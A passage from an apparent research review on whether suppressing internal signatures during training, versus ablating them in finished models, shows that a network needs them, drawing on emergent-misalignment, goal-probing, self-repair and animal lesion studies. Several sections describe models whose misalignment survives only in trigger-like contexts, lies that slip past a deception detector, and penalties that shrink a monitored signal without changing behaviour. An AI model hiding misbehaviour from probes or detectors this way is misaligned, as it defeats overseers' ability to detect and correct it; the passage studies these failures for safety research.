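Removing the subspace from the finished model left most of its misalignment in place, but training with the subspace removed produced no misalignment. The subspace may matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for expressing it. Other possible explanations are that the finished model could produce the behaviour in other ways, or that removing the subspace at test time was a weaker intervention than removing it during training.

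The training experiment is hard to interpret because the model's score for giving the narrow bad advice also fell, from 0.902 to 0.000. The model may have shown no broad misalignment only because it never learned the narrow behaviour that would have generalised. Nadaf warns that the narrow and broad scores are not independent, because both come from the same rating of how aligned an answer is. BLOCK-EM and Drake and Eberstadt's experiment with insecure code avoid this problem, since their models still learned most of the narrow task. Another limitation is that the random control matched the number of directions removed but not how much of the model's activity they carried.

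Blocking the same subspace in the weight updates barely changed misalignment, which was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it. The model still learned the narrow task. This is probably because a weight update can activate a direction without writing along it, by changing the input to a later layer whose existing weights already write along that direction. The signature may therefore still appear in the activations when the weight updates are constrained, so it has to be measured there.

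### How much a low rate proves

All these experiments rely on a percentage of misaligned answers, and recent work questions how meaningful that number is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that it depends on the judge and the scoring threshold, and that a general loss of ability can look like misalignment. BLOCK-EM counts incoherent answers separately and uses two judges, which helps, but its rates can't be compared with those from studies that ask different questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that superficial properties of the training data, such as answer length, strongly affect whether misalignment appears and how easily it can be reversed. It also finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures. If the signature varies between datasets, blocking a fixed set of features may work on some and miss the mechanism on others. BLOCK-EM's transfer across six domains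 is evidence against this for its own data.

A more serious problem for necessity claims is that a behaviour may seem to be gone when it has only become conditional. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked it to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembles the training data. Similar conditional misalignment remained after further fine-tuning on harmless data, and after training with prompts that presented the bad behaviour as acceptable.

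Dubiński and colleagues did not test feature blocking, so BLOCK-EM may not share this weakness. But BLOCK-EM's evaluation questions were general ones, chosen to be unrelated to the training domain. A model whose answers to them were misaligned 2.8% of the time might do much worse on questions that involve money, such as how to treat an elderly relative who is about to change a will. Asking such questions after one epoch would show whether the penalty had prevented the broad misalignment or confined it to contexts that resemble the training data.

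## Goal representations: what has been located and how suppression would test it

BLOCK-EM suppressed features that affect a model's general disposition. A similar test for goals would suppress an agent's internal representation of its goal, then check whether the agent still pursues that goal. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers have located candidate goal representations in small agents that solve mazes and puzzles, but much of what they found may be information that any competent agent would need, whatever its goal.

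### Goals and task information

Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that goals control behaviour and combine flexibly with knowledge. Psychologists test for this flexibility in rats by changing an outcome the animal has learned to expect. If they move the water in a maze, a rat with a goal should stop running to the old place, while a rat with only a habit should keep going there.

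*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines an artificial agent's goal as a compact description of the goal paired with a function that measures progress towards it. Under this definition, a record of where the cheese is in a maze could serve as the description, but it would not be a goal without the function.

Suppose an agent scores each square x of a maze by

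V(x) = w · closeness(x, cheese) + v · closeness(x, corner)

and moves towards squares with high scores. If w is positive, the agent is drawn to the cheese, and if w is negative, it is repelled. Both agents need to know where the cheese is, so the cheese's position is information and the goal lies in w and v. If w never changes, training can build it into the network's weights without any activation that represents it. A probe would then have nothing to detect, and a penalty on activations would have nothing to suppress.

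### The maze network and its cheese channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

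About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly matches the maze. By looking at these grids, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's position. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. At the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, this changed the most likely action in 40% of cases when the other maze's cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

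A second measurement fits less well. Averaged over all squares, action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the other maze's cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese-tracking channels therefore also affect behaviour through something other than the cheese's position.

Setting one activation in channel 55 to a high value often made the agent head for the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps along the path. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are per-step probabilities, so the chance of following a whole path without error is much lower. At 0.695 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without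 a wrong move only about 3% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the 11 channels do not cover.

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the edits seem to change the cheese's apparent position rather than w. Any agent drawn to cheese would head for the wrong place if its network misrepresented where the cheese was. Another of their experiments also suggests this. They subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, which made the agent much less likely to seek it. The subtraction often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and it worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. If it had reduced the agent's attraction to cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was.

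The goal might be easier to find in later layers. The blog post *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes channels in the same network's last convolutional layer that represent up, right, down and left. The directions they represent lead to the cheese when it is in the training corner, but often lead to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. These channels reflect the agent's choice of target, though they may represent only the next move.

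### Plans in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a Sokoban-playing agent's activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

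To test whether these plans affect behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired first move to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The ranges cover the network's three layers:

| Route changed | Success with learned directions | Success with random directions |
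|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 90.1% to 98.8% | 27.8% to 33.7% |
| A box's | 56.2% to 80.6% | 4.1% to 31.5% |

The plans help control the agent. But in every successful case the agent still put all the boxes on targets, so the edit changed only how it pursued its goal.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had found plans in an agent with the same architecture, and these plans predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied that agent in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and read the plans directly from individual channels. They classified 59 of 96 channels as path channels, which store future moves of the agent or the boxes. At each step, they erased the memory of the chosen channels, so these held only what the network could recompute from a single view of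 the board.

| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The agent therefore depends heavily on stored plans, although it still solved some levels after the erasure. The result doesn't show where the goal is represented, because an agent that kept the goal of putting boxes on targets but lost its stored plan would also fail. Eight of the other channels mainly record where the targets are. Erasing their memory is a weak test of whether the agent needs them, since its input shows the targets at every step.

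The goal may be in the weights. Taufeeque and colleagues found fixed filters that start path segments at the boxes and targets and extend these segments until they meet. Since every level has the same goal, these filters could direct the agent to the targets without any activation that represents the goal of reaching them.

### A goal given in a prompt

Language-model agents usually receive their goal as text, so it can vary from task to task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square. On 11 × 11 grids, a non-linear probe identified the contents of 75.7% of the cells from the model's activations, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The non-linear probe usually placed the goal in roughly the right area.

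The decoded maps explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. The rest could come from planning errors, an imperfect probe or weaker pursuit of the goal.

In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent had moved. This changed the model's choice of action only when they replaced activations in all layers at once. Penalizing the representation of the goal's position in a single layer would therefore probably still let that information affect the model's actions through other layers.

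Arghal and colleagues also placed a useless key in some grids. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and when two routes were equally short, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. They suggest that the model may have learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. The model's knowledge of the key's location cannot by itself explain why it was drawn to the key.

### The nearest training experiments

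Three studies intervene on goals during training, but none suppresses a located goal representation. The closest is *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its agent learns a vector ψ(s) for each state s and tends to move toward states where ψ(s)ᵀψ(g) is high, where g is the goal. The researchers set ψ(s) = −ψ(g) for every state in one room, which gave that room the lowest possible similarity to the goal. The agent avoided the room during training and testing, and reached the goal by another route. The intervention changed how the room was represented but left the goal's vector in use.

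*Gradient Routing* (2024) reports training an agent to reach two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts. When a label showed which kind the agent had reached, training updated only the module assigned to that kind. Running the diamond module alone then produced an agent that preferred diamonds. This puts each goal in a known module, which could help researchers validate a suppression test. But each module also contains navigation skills, so removing one would remove those skills along with the goal.

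Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, used a penalty, but applied it to behaviour. Their agent maximised

E[r] + β I(A; G | S),

where r is the reward and the second term measures how much its actions A reveal about its goal G in a given state S. A negative β trains the agent to hide its goal from an observer. The agent can still represent the goal internally, so the penalty does not test whether it needs that representation.

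### A test for the maze agent

Retraining the maze agent with a penalty on how accurately a probe can read the cheese's position would not show whether the network represents a goal. The penalty would remove information that the task requires. If the cheese could be anywhere, the agent would have to search for it blindly, so its performance would fall with or without a goal representation.

Testing in the original training mazes could produce the opposite error, in which cheese-seeking appears to survive suppression when it has not. The cheese was always near the top-right corner, so an agent could go there and wander until it found the cheese. Two related networks, trained with the cheese only in the top-right square or the top-right 2 × 2 squares, did not pursue cheese farther from the corner.

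A better experiment would train one agent on two tasks that both require the cheese's position. Every maze would contain a piece of cheese and two coins in random places, and the colour of the border would show which task applied:

- **Seek:** the agent earns a reward for reaching the cheese.
- **Landmark:** the agent earns a reward for reaching the coin that is farther from the cheese.

Reaching any object would end the episode. The coins should often be at similar distances from the cheese, so that the agent has to locate it accurately in both tasks.

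The experimenter could then show the network the same maze m with each border colour and compare its activations at the cheese's position. If a_k is the activation of channel k there, the penalty would be

S = E_m [Σ_k (a_k(m, seek) − a_k(m, landmark))²].

A channel with an activation of 5 in both tasks adds nothing to the penalty, while one with 5 in the seek task and 1 in the landmark task adds 16. The penalty therefore applies only to activity that marks the cheese as the target, and the network can still record the cheese's position at any strength, as long as the strength is the same in both tasks.

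Training an ordinary two-task agent without the penalty would show whether such a signature exists. If S is close to zero in the middle layers, there is nothing to suppress. If S is large, the experimenter can copy the activations at the cheese's position from the landmark task into the seek task. If the agent then stops going to the cheese, the signature is necessary for seeking the cheese in that finished model.

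New agents would then train with λS added to the usual loss. They should start from random weights, because goals learned early can persist. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach one object and then another, and found that preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. An existing cheese-seeking network might likewise keep its old goal in a form the penalty does not cover.

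The middle layers are the best place to start applying the penalty. In the earliest layers, the network may not yet have combined the border colour with the cheese's position. In the last layers, activations have to differ between the tasks because the correct moves differ, so a penalty there could suppress the behaviour itself. Measuring S in layers after the penalised ones would show whether the signature reappears.

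After training, new probes should check that the middle layers still contain both the cheese's position and the border colour. The possible results would then be:

| Seek task | Landmark task | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | The agent can learn to seek cheese without this signature |
| Fails | Survives | The signature may be necessary for learning to make the cheese a target |
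| Fails | Fails | The penalty may have removed needed information or caused general damage |
| Survives | Fails | The agent may be seeking the cheese whatever the border colour |

If the agent still learned both tasks with this signature suppressed, that would show the signature isn't necessary for learning, but not that the agent has no goal representation. The network could represent the target one square away from the cheese, much as the copying heads in Şahin and colleagues' experiment shifted their attention by one token, or represent it only in a later layer. A new probe trained to find the current target (the cheese in one task, a coin in the other) could detect such substitutes.

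If only the seek task fails, the agent's mistakes would help explain why. Going to the farther coin would suggest that it was following the landmark rule in both tasks. If a probe could still read the border colour, the agent would still represent the instruction but not use it. Wandering would suggest a more general problem with navigation. A matched control could apply the same penalty at a random open square.

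Reaching the cheese in ordinary mazes is also not enough to show that the agent has a goal. Moving the cheese partway through an episode would test whether the agent changes course or continues along its old route. Offering pairs of objects without a border that indicates the task would show whether an agent trained under the penalty still prefers cheese. Brown and Young ran a similar test, with 100 episodes for each pair, and gave every object a preference score. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the others.

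## Why ablation and suppression can disagree

Removing the refusal direction from a finished chat model stops most refusals, yet a model trained without that direction can still refuse. In Nadaf's study of emergent misalignment, by contrast, removing a subspace had a larger effect during training than in the finished model. Ablation and suppression can disagree like this because a network may work around a missing part in three ways, which affect the two tests differently. Ablation can also cause damage largely unrelated to what the removed part contributed.

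### Three ways around a missing part

A network may have redundancy, meaning spare routes that exist before anyone intervenes. In the primate brain, for example, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, notes that losing either area causes only temporary deficits, while losing both causes lasting ones. An experimenter who destroyed one area at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

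Redundancy makes ablation understate a part's importance. It also helps a behaviour survive suppression during training. Survival shows that the behaviour does not need the suppressed part, but an experimenter may wrongly conclude that training built a substitute that already existed. Suppression can instead harm the behaviour if it covers every copy at once. The penalty on syntactic attention applied to all heads, so it could have harmed an ability that would survive the removal of any single head.

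In self-repair, later parts of the network restore some of the output lost to an ablation in the same forward pass, without any change to the weights. This also makes ablation understate a part's importance. If researchers remove a direction in the forward pass during training, self-repair can preserve some of the behaviour from the first training step. Training then has less to rebuild, so the behaviour is again more likely to survive.

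Compensation requires the weights to change, as when w₂ took over from w₁ in the two-weight model, so it cannot affect an ablation. In a suppression experiment, it makes the safe behaviour more likely to survive, however much the original model depended on the signature. Researchers can also try to block the routes by which the model compensates. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest constraining several layers or adjusting the penalty's strength during training.

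When an experiment starts from a trained model, removing the signature and measuring the behaviour before any further training helps to separate compensation from the other two. If the behaviour survives, the model could already produce it without the signature. If it disappears and then returns during training, the weights must have changed. The refusal experiments followed the second pattern, although this check cannot show whether training created a new mechanism or strengthened a weak one. The check also cannot be used on networks trained from random weights, which have no behaviour to test at the start.

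### Self-repair in language models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a language model with seven billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then measured the change in the logit (the score a token gets before scores are converted into probabilities) of the model's preferred next token.

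They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when later layers can respond to the ablation. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation also deprives later layers of information.

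When a middle layer was ablated, later layers made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in the preferred token's logit. A later attention layer increased its contribution, and late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named the attention layer's response after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

Earlier researchers had suspected that networks learn self-repair because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The model in this study was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that gradient descent itself sometimes breaks components during training, which would favour networks that keep working when a component fails.

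Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads and ordinary text. Their main experiment removed each head of Pythia-1B in turn and measured the effect on a million tokens. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

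Removing attention heads in the later layers of several models often led to self-repair, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Self-repair also occurred for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later attention or MLP layer could compensate.

The explanation there is layer normalization, a step that divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

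Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.51 reduction, although no other component has replaced the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30% to layer normalization, as a rough indication, but describe this figure in one place as a share of the self-repair and in another as a share of the head's direct effect. Much of the remaining self-repair came from small sets of neurons that normally oppose the head. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x.

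Rushing and Nanda also informally observe that induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. If so, ablating copying heads may be less prone to this error than ablating other heads.

### Repair or an existing counterweight

Self-repair can make ablation misleading, depending on how the repair works. In the last example, the head and the neuron together contributed 0.3x all along, so the ablation correctly measured how much the output depended on the head, while the direct effect overstated it. But if a spare head takes over only after the original head is removed, ablation understates how much the original head was contributing.

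Research suggests that counterweights are common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of language models. In five of them, each layer tended to partly reverse the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer could instead push in the direction of the missing contribution, especially early in the network. They caution that such extreme changes create states that do not occur in normal use, and that the response to removal may have a separate cause.

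The pattern develops during training. In OLMo 7B, a model with public checkpoints, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. A network trained with a part suppressed may therefore never learn to counteract that part, so its later layers would differ from those of an ordinary network.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes a stronger claim about indirect object identification, a standard test in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads copy the correct name to the output, and earlier studies found other heads that seemed to compensate when researchers removed the copying heads. In the new analysis, all seven heads that fitted the paper's model of compensation were counterweights, meaning that they already opposed the copying in the intact network.

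*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in a vision model with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the removed block computed. Self-repair depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance, so layer normalization alone would not explain it.

Backup heads can also be hard to find by removing heads one at a time. GPT-2 small has eight known backups for the three main heads that copy names. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the other 141 heads in two ways and measures how often a backup ranks above a non-backup. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed scored 0.94. Before a suppression experiment, researchers could use the second ranking to look for backup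 routes and decide whether to suppress those too.

### When ablation breaks something else

Ablation can also overstate a part's importance. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that the model was using, and only this kind of damage shows that the model relied on the part. Spoofing inserts a value that misleads later layers, either because it indicates a different input or because it conflicts with everything else they receive.

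Suppose a component outputs 10 + s, where s is +1 or −1 equally often, and a later layer subtracts 10 to recover s. The three usual replacements all remove the information about s, but they do very different amounts of damage:

| Replacement | What the later layer computes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | 101 |
| The component's average, 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Its output on a random other input (resampling) | +1 or −1, wrong half the time | 2 |

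An error of 1 is the best any replacement can achieve without information about s. Zero ablation adds another 100 points because it gives the later layer a value it never received in training. Resampling keeps the component's output within its normal range, but half the time that output encodes the wrong value of s.

The average is the best choice here because the later layer is linear. In a real network, the average may be a value that no input produces, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. Li and Janson therefore search for the constant that does the least damage,

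a* = argmin_a E[loss when the component always outputs a],

where the loss compares the ablated model's predictions with the original ones. They tested this on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the average. Most of what the three standard methods measured was therefore spoofing.

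Resampling does better on a different measure. Rushing and Nanda checked how often removing one head in Pythia-160M changed layer normalization in a way that enlarged the remaining logits. On the tokens where the head mattered most, this happened 100% of the time with zero ablation, 98.75% with averaging and 90.66% with resampling. Zero ablation did worst on both measures, and Rushing and Nanda advise against it. Agreement between averaging and resampling would be better evidence than either result alone.

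Even combining two normal activations can produce an abnormal one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a circle. If the circle is centred at (0, 0) with radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. They found that three common types of intervention pushed activations outside the normal range. Many of these changes may be harmless because they do not affect what later layers compute, but others can activate pathways that the model does not normally use.

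Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to measure how often this happens. Their interventions were meant to switch a model's answer, for example from "is" to "are". In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successful interventions depended on individual neurons outside their normal range. In one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30%. These rates do not carry over to ablation, which removes a behaviour instead of redirecting it. The method was also unreliable when each neuron stayed in its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

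Suppression during training mostly avoids this error because the rest of the network can adapt to what is missing. With ablation, the type of failure can help show whether the intervention has merely broken the model. If a chat model gives a coherent answer to a harmful request after losing its refusal direction, that is much stronger evidence that it relied on the direction to refuse than incoherent text would be.

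Even a clean ablation of a finished model may not reveal what a part did during learning. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied Pythia-160M on the same name task. Early in training, the model goes through a phase in which it prefers the repeated name, which is wrong. They replaced the activations at the second mention of that name with random vectors of the same size. They measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one:

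| Stage of training | Before replacement | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.167 |
| Final model, step 143,000 | +3.790 | −0.336 |

The same intervention helped the early model and badly hurt the final one. An experimenter who saw only the second row would have no reason to suspect that activations at this position once made the model's answers worse.

### The same disagreement in animals

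Biologists have long compared temporary and permanent interference with the same system, and the results often conflict. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they injected the motor cortex of five rats with a drug that silences neurons, performance dropped sharply and the paw movements became disordered. But rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed performed normally when first tested 5 to 10 days later. In one rat that underwent both procedures, the drug disrupted the skill, but the skill was intact ten days after the lesion, without any practice in between.

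Otchy and colleagues found the same contrast in zebra finches. Silencing a brain area called Nif made the birds' songs resemble the babbling of young birds. Birds that had permanently lost Nif sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days after surgery.

Recordings from birds with a lesion on one side explained the difference. Nif sends signals to HVC, an area that controls song. Right after the lesion, HVC activity fell and its pattern changed, but both recovered with the song over the following days. A simulation in which neurons adjusted their own firing thresholds reproduced this recovery. The sudden loss of input had stopped HVC from working normally, even though Nif supplied nothing essential to the song. An ablation can mislead in the same way if it pushes later layers outside their normal range.

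Otchy and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that rats need motor cortex to learn the lever task. Motor cortex thus seems necessary for learning the skill but not for performing it later. The temporary silencing would have obscured this difference.

In a comparable case from genetics, the changes are present from early development. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues studied egfl7, a gene involved in building blood vessels in zebrafish, in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (2015). A knockout disables a gene by mutation, while a knockdown leaves the gene intact and blocks its product. Knockdown caused severe blood vessel defects, but most knockout fish looked normal, and fewer than 5% had brain haemorrhages.

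The mutants were largely protected from the defects seen after knockdown because they had increased the activity of related genes called emilins, which the knockdown did not do. Rossi and colleagues bred fish that carried one mutated copy of the gene, injected their offspring with the knockdown agent, and selected 32 embryos with defects. If the defects had come mainly from side effects of the knockdown, about 8 of these embryos should have had two mutated copies, but only 3 did. Many embryos with the knockdown recovered when the researchers gave them emilin products.

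Sztal, McKaige and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage*, found the same pattern in a muscle gene. Mutant fish had only mild defects because a related gene had become more active, while knockdown caused more serious damage.

### Where the parallel with training fails

The rats and finches recovered without practice because living neurons regulate their own activity. A network has no such process once training ends, so an ablated model will perform just as badly ten days later. Further training can restore the behaviour, but it creates no pressure to do so if the loss doesn't depend on that behaviour.

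Genetic compensation also differs from gradient descent in what triggers it. Rossi and colleagues found that a related gene responded when they mutated the gene for another protein, Vegfaa, but not when they blocked the protein's function without mutating its gene. The trigger therefore seems to come before the loss of function. *Genetic compensation*, a review of such cases, suggests that cells may react to the damaged gene or to the faulty RNA copied from it. Gradient descent, by contrast, responds to damage only through its effect on the training loss.

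Some genetic compensation looks more like self-repair. The review describes a gene, Rpl22, whose protein normally holds back a closely related gene. When Rpl22 is missing, the related gene becomes more active and takes over. A network can behave similarly when one head normally keeps another from acting.

The closest biological match to training-time suppression is an experiment in which the interference continued while the animals adapted. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that zebra finches need for singing. The birds' songs were severely disturbed for about two months and then recovered, although activity in the circuit returned only partly to normal. An experiment that stopped after one month would have missed the recovery.

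Even in animals, the recovery of a behaviour after brain damage is ambiguous. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that the damaged area may never have been directly involved, or that another area may have taken over. The same two explanations apply when a model's behaviour survives suppression.

### The cases side by side

The table is a rough comparison because most of the experiments on AI models did not include both tests on the same model, and some involved steering the finished model without ablating anything.

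| Signature and behaviour | Intervention on finished models | Suppression during training | Did training reward the behaviour? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-selective neurons, image recognition | Little effect on overall accuracy, more on some classes | Accuracy mostly survives | Yes | Spare routes, and a different solution learned in training |
| Syntactic attention, grammar | Pruning specialised heads does more harm than pruning others | Grammar gets worse but stays above chance | Indirectly | No clear conflict: slower learning, or damage from the penalty |
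| Induction heads, few-shot learning | Little effect in large models if function-vector heads remain | Few-shot accuracy survives | Yes, on the remaining tokens | No conflict: other heads do most of the work |
| Refusal direction, refusal | Most refusals disappear | Refusal survives | Yes | Compensation |
| Signs of deception, lying | Steering reduces lying | Lying survives when the detector misses enough lies | Yes, if undetected | Lies that avoid the detector |
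| 20 features, emergent misalignment | Steering reduces misalignment | Misalignment nearly vanishes, then returns | Indirectly | Compensation, or a spare route that grew stronger |
| Subspace, emergent misalignment | Misalignment falls by about a third | No misalignment, but the narrow task also fails | Indirectly | Spare routes in the finished model, or failure to learn the task |

The behaviours that training rewarded directly all survived suppression, while those it rewarded only indirectly became weaker, at least at first. We would expect this if compensation explains much of the survival. But the cases differ in model, method and length of training, so the pattern is only suggestive. Running the same suppression with and without a direct reward for the behaviour would test whether the reward explains the difference.

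### What each combination of results supports

**The behaviour is lost after ablation but survives suppression.** This is the result for refusal and the most informative of the four. The ablation suggests that the finished model relied on the signature, but only if the damage came from deletion and not from spoofing. Researchers can test this by trying different replacement values and by ablating random targets of the same size. If the ablation fails these checks, the original model may never have needed the signature, and we need not assume that training built a substitute.

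If the behaviour is lost after both ablation and suppression, the mechanism could be necessary in both senses, or each test could have its own unrelated error. Syntactic attention comes closest to this result. The case for necessity is stronger if random controls leave the behaviour intact in both tests, the suppressed models have stopped improving, and training rewarded the behaviour throughout.

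A behaviour can survive both ablation and suppression, as few-shot learning does without strong induction heads. The original model may still have used the signature, with backup heads compensating when it was removed. Removing the signature together with its likely backups can help test this. If the behaviour then disappears, but removing the backups alone does little, the signature was probably one of several mechanisms that could produce the behaviour. If the behaviour still survives, the signature may be a by-product, or the search may have missed a backup.

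**A behaviour may survive ablation but be lost under suppression.** Nadaf's result is closer to this pattern, although the ablation did reduce misalignment. The signature may help the model learn a behaviour that it can later perform without the signature, as motor cortex seems to do for rats. Alternatively, the suppression may have covered spare copies that the ablation left intact, or it may have damaged learning in general. Varying when suppression starts can help separate these explanations. If early suppression prevents the behaviour but suppression after it has formed leaves it intact, the signature probably matters for learning. If late suppression also destroys the behaviour, spare copies or general damage become more likely, and a matched control can help tell them apart.

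## Whether the penalty hit its target, and what else it changed

The results of any suppression experiment can be misleading if the penalty lowers the mechanism's measured signature without stopping the mechanism, or if it damages something else that the behaviour needs.

### A smaller signature with the same output

Suppose a model passes its input through two weights in a row, so that its output is

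ŷ = b · a · x,

and treat a as the signature. With a = b = 1, the output is x and a penalty of a² equals 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 10, the output is still x but the penalty is 0.01. The penalty has fallen a hundredfold without changing the output for any input.

Ordinary gradient descent moves towards this solution. The loss is

L = (1 − ab)² + λa².

When the penalty lowers a, the product ab drops below 1, and training then raises b to reduce the error. With λ = 1 and b fixed at 1, the best value of a is 0.5 and the output is 0.5x. If b grows to 10, the best value of a is about 0.099 and the output is 0.99x. Setting a to zero would still remove the whole output, so the model depends on a as much as before.

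The loss used to train sparse autoencoders penalizes feature activations. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that a network can make this penalty arbitrarily small by scaling the activations down and the dictionary's directions up. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, adds that interventions using the same coefficient in two dictionaries may not be equally strong.

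A penalty on a chat model's activations can weaken a signal without reducing its effect if later layers can become more sensitive to it. Freezing those layers, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did in some runs, prevents this. Layer normalization can also undo the suppression. If a model shrinks its whole residual stream to a tenth of its size, the penalty (rᵀh)² falls a hundredfold, but normalization restores the scale before the next layer uses the stream. Measuring rᵀh/‖h‖, the signature relative to the size of the stream, would reveal this.

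### Attention falls, but the information still flows

The same thing happens in real networks. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to classify biographies by gender. They had labelled each biography by its pronouns, so a model needed the pronouns for high accuracy. They then penalized attention to them:

L = L_task − λ log(1 − αᵀm).

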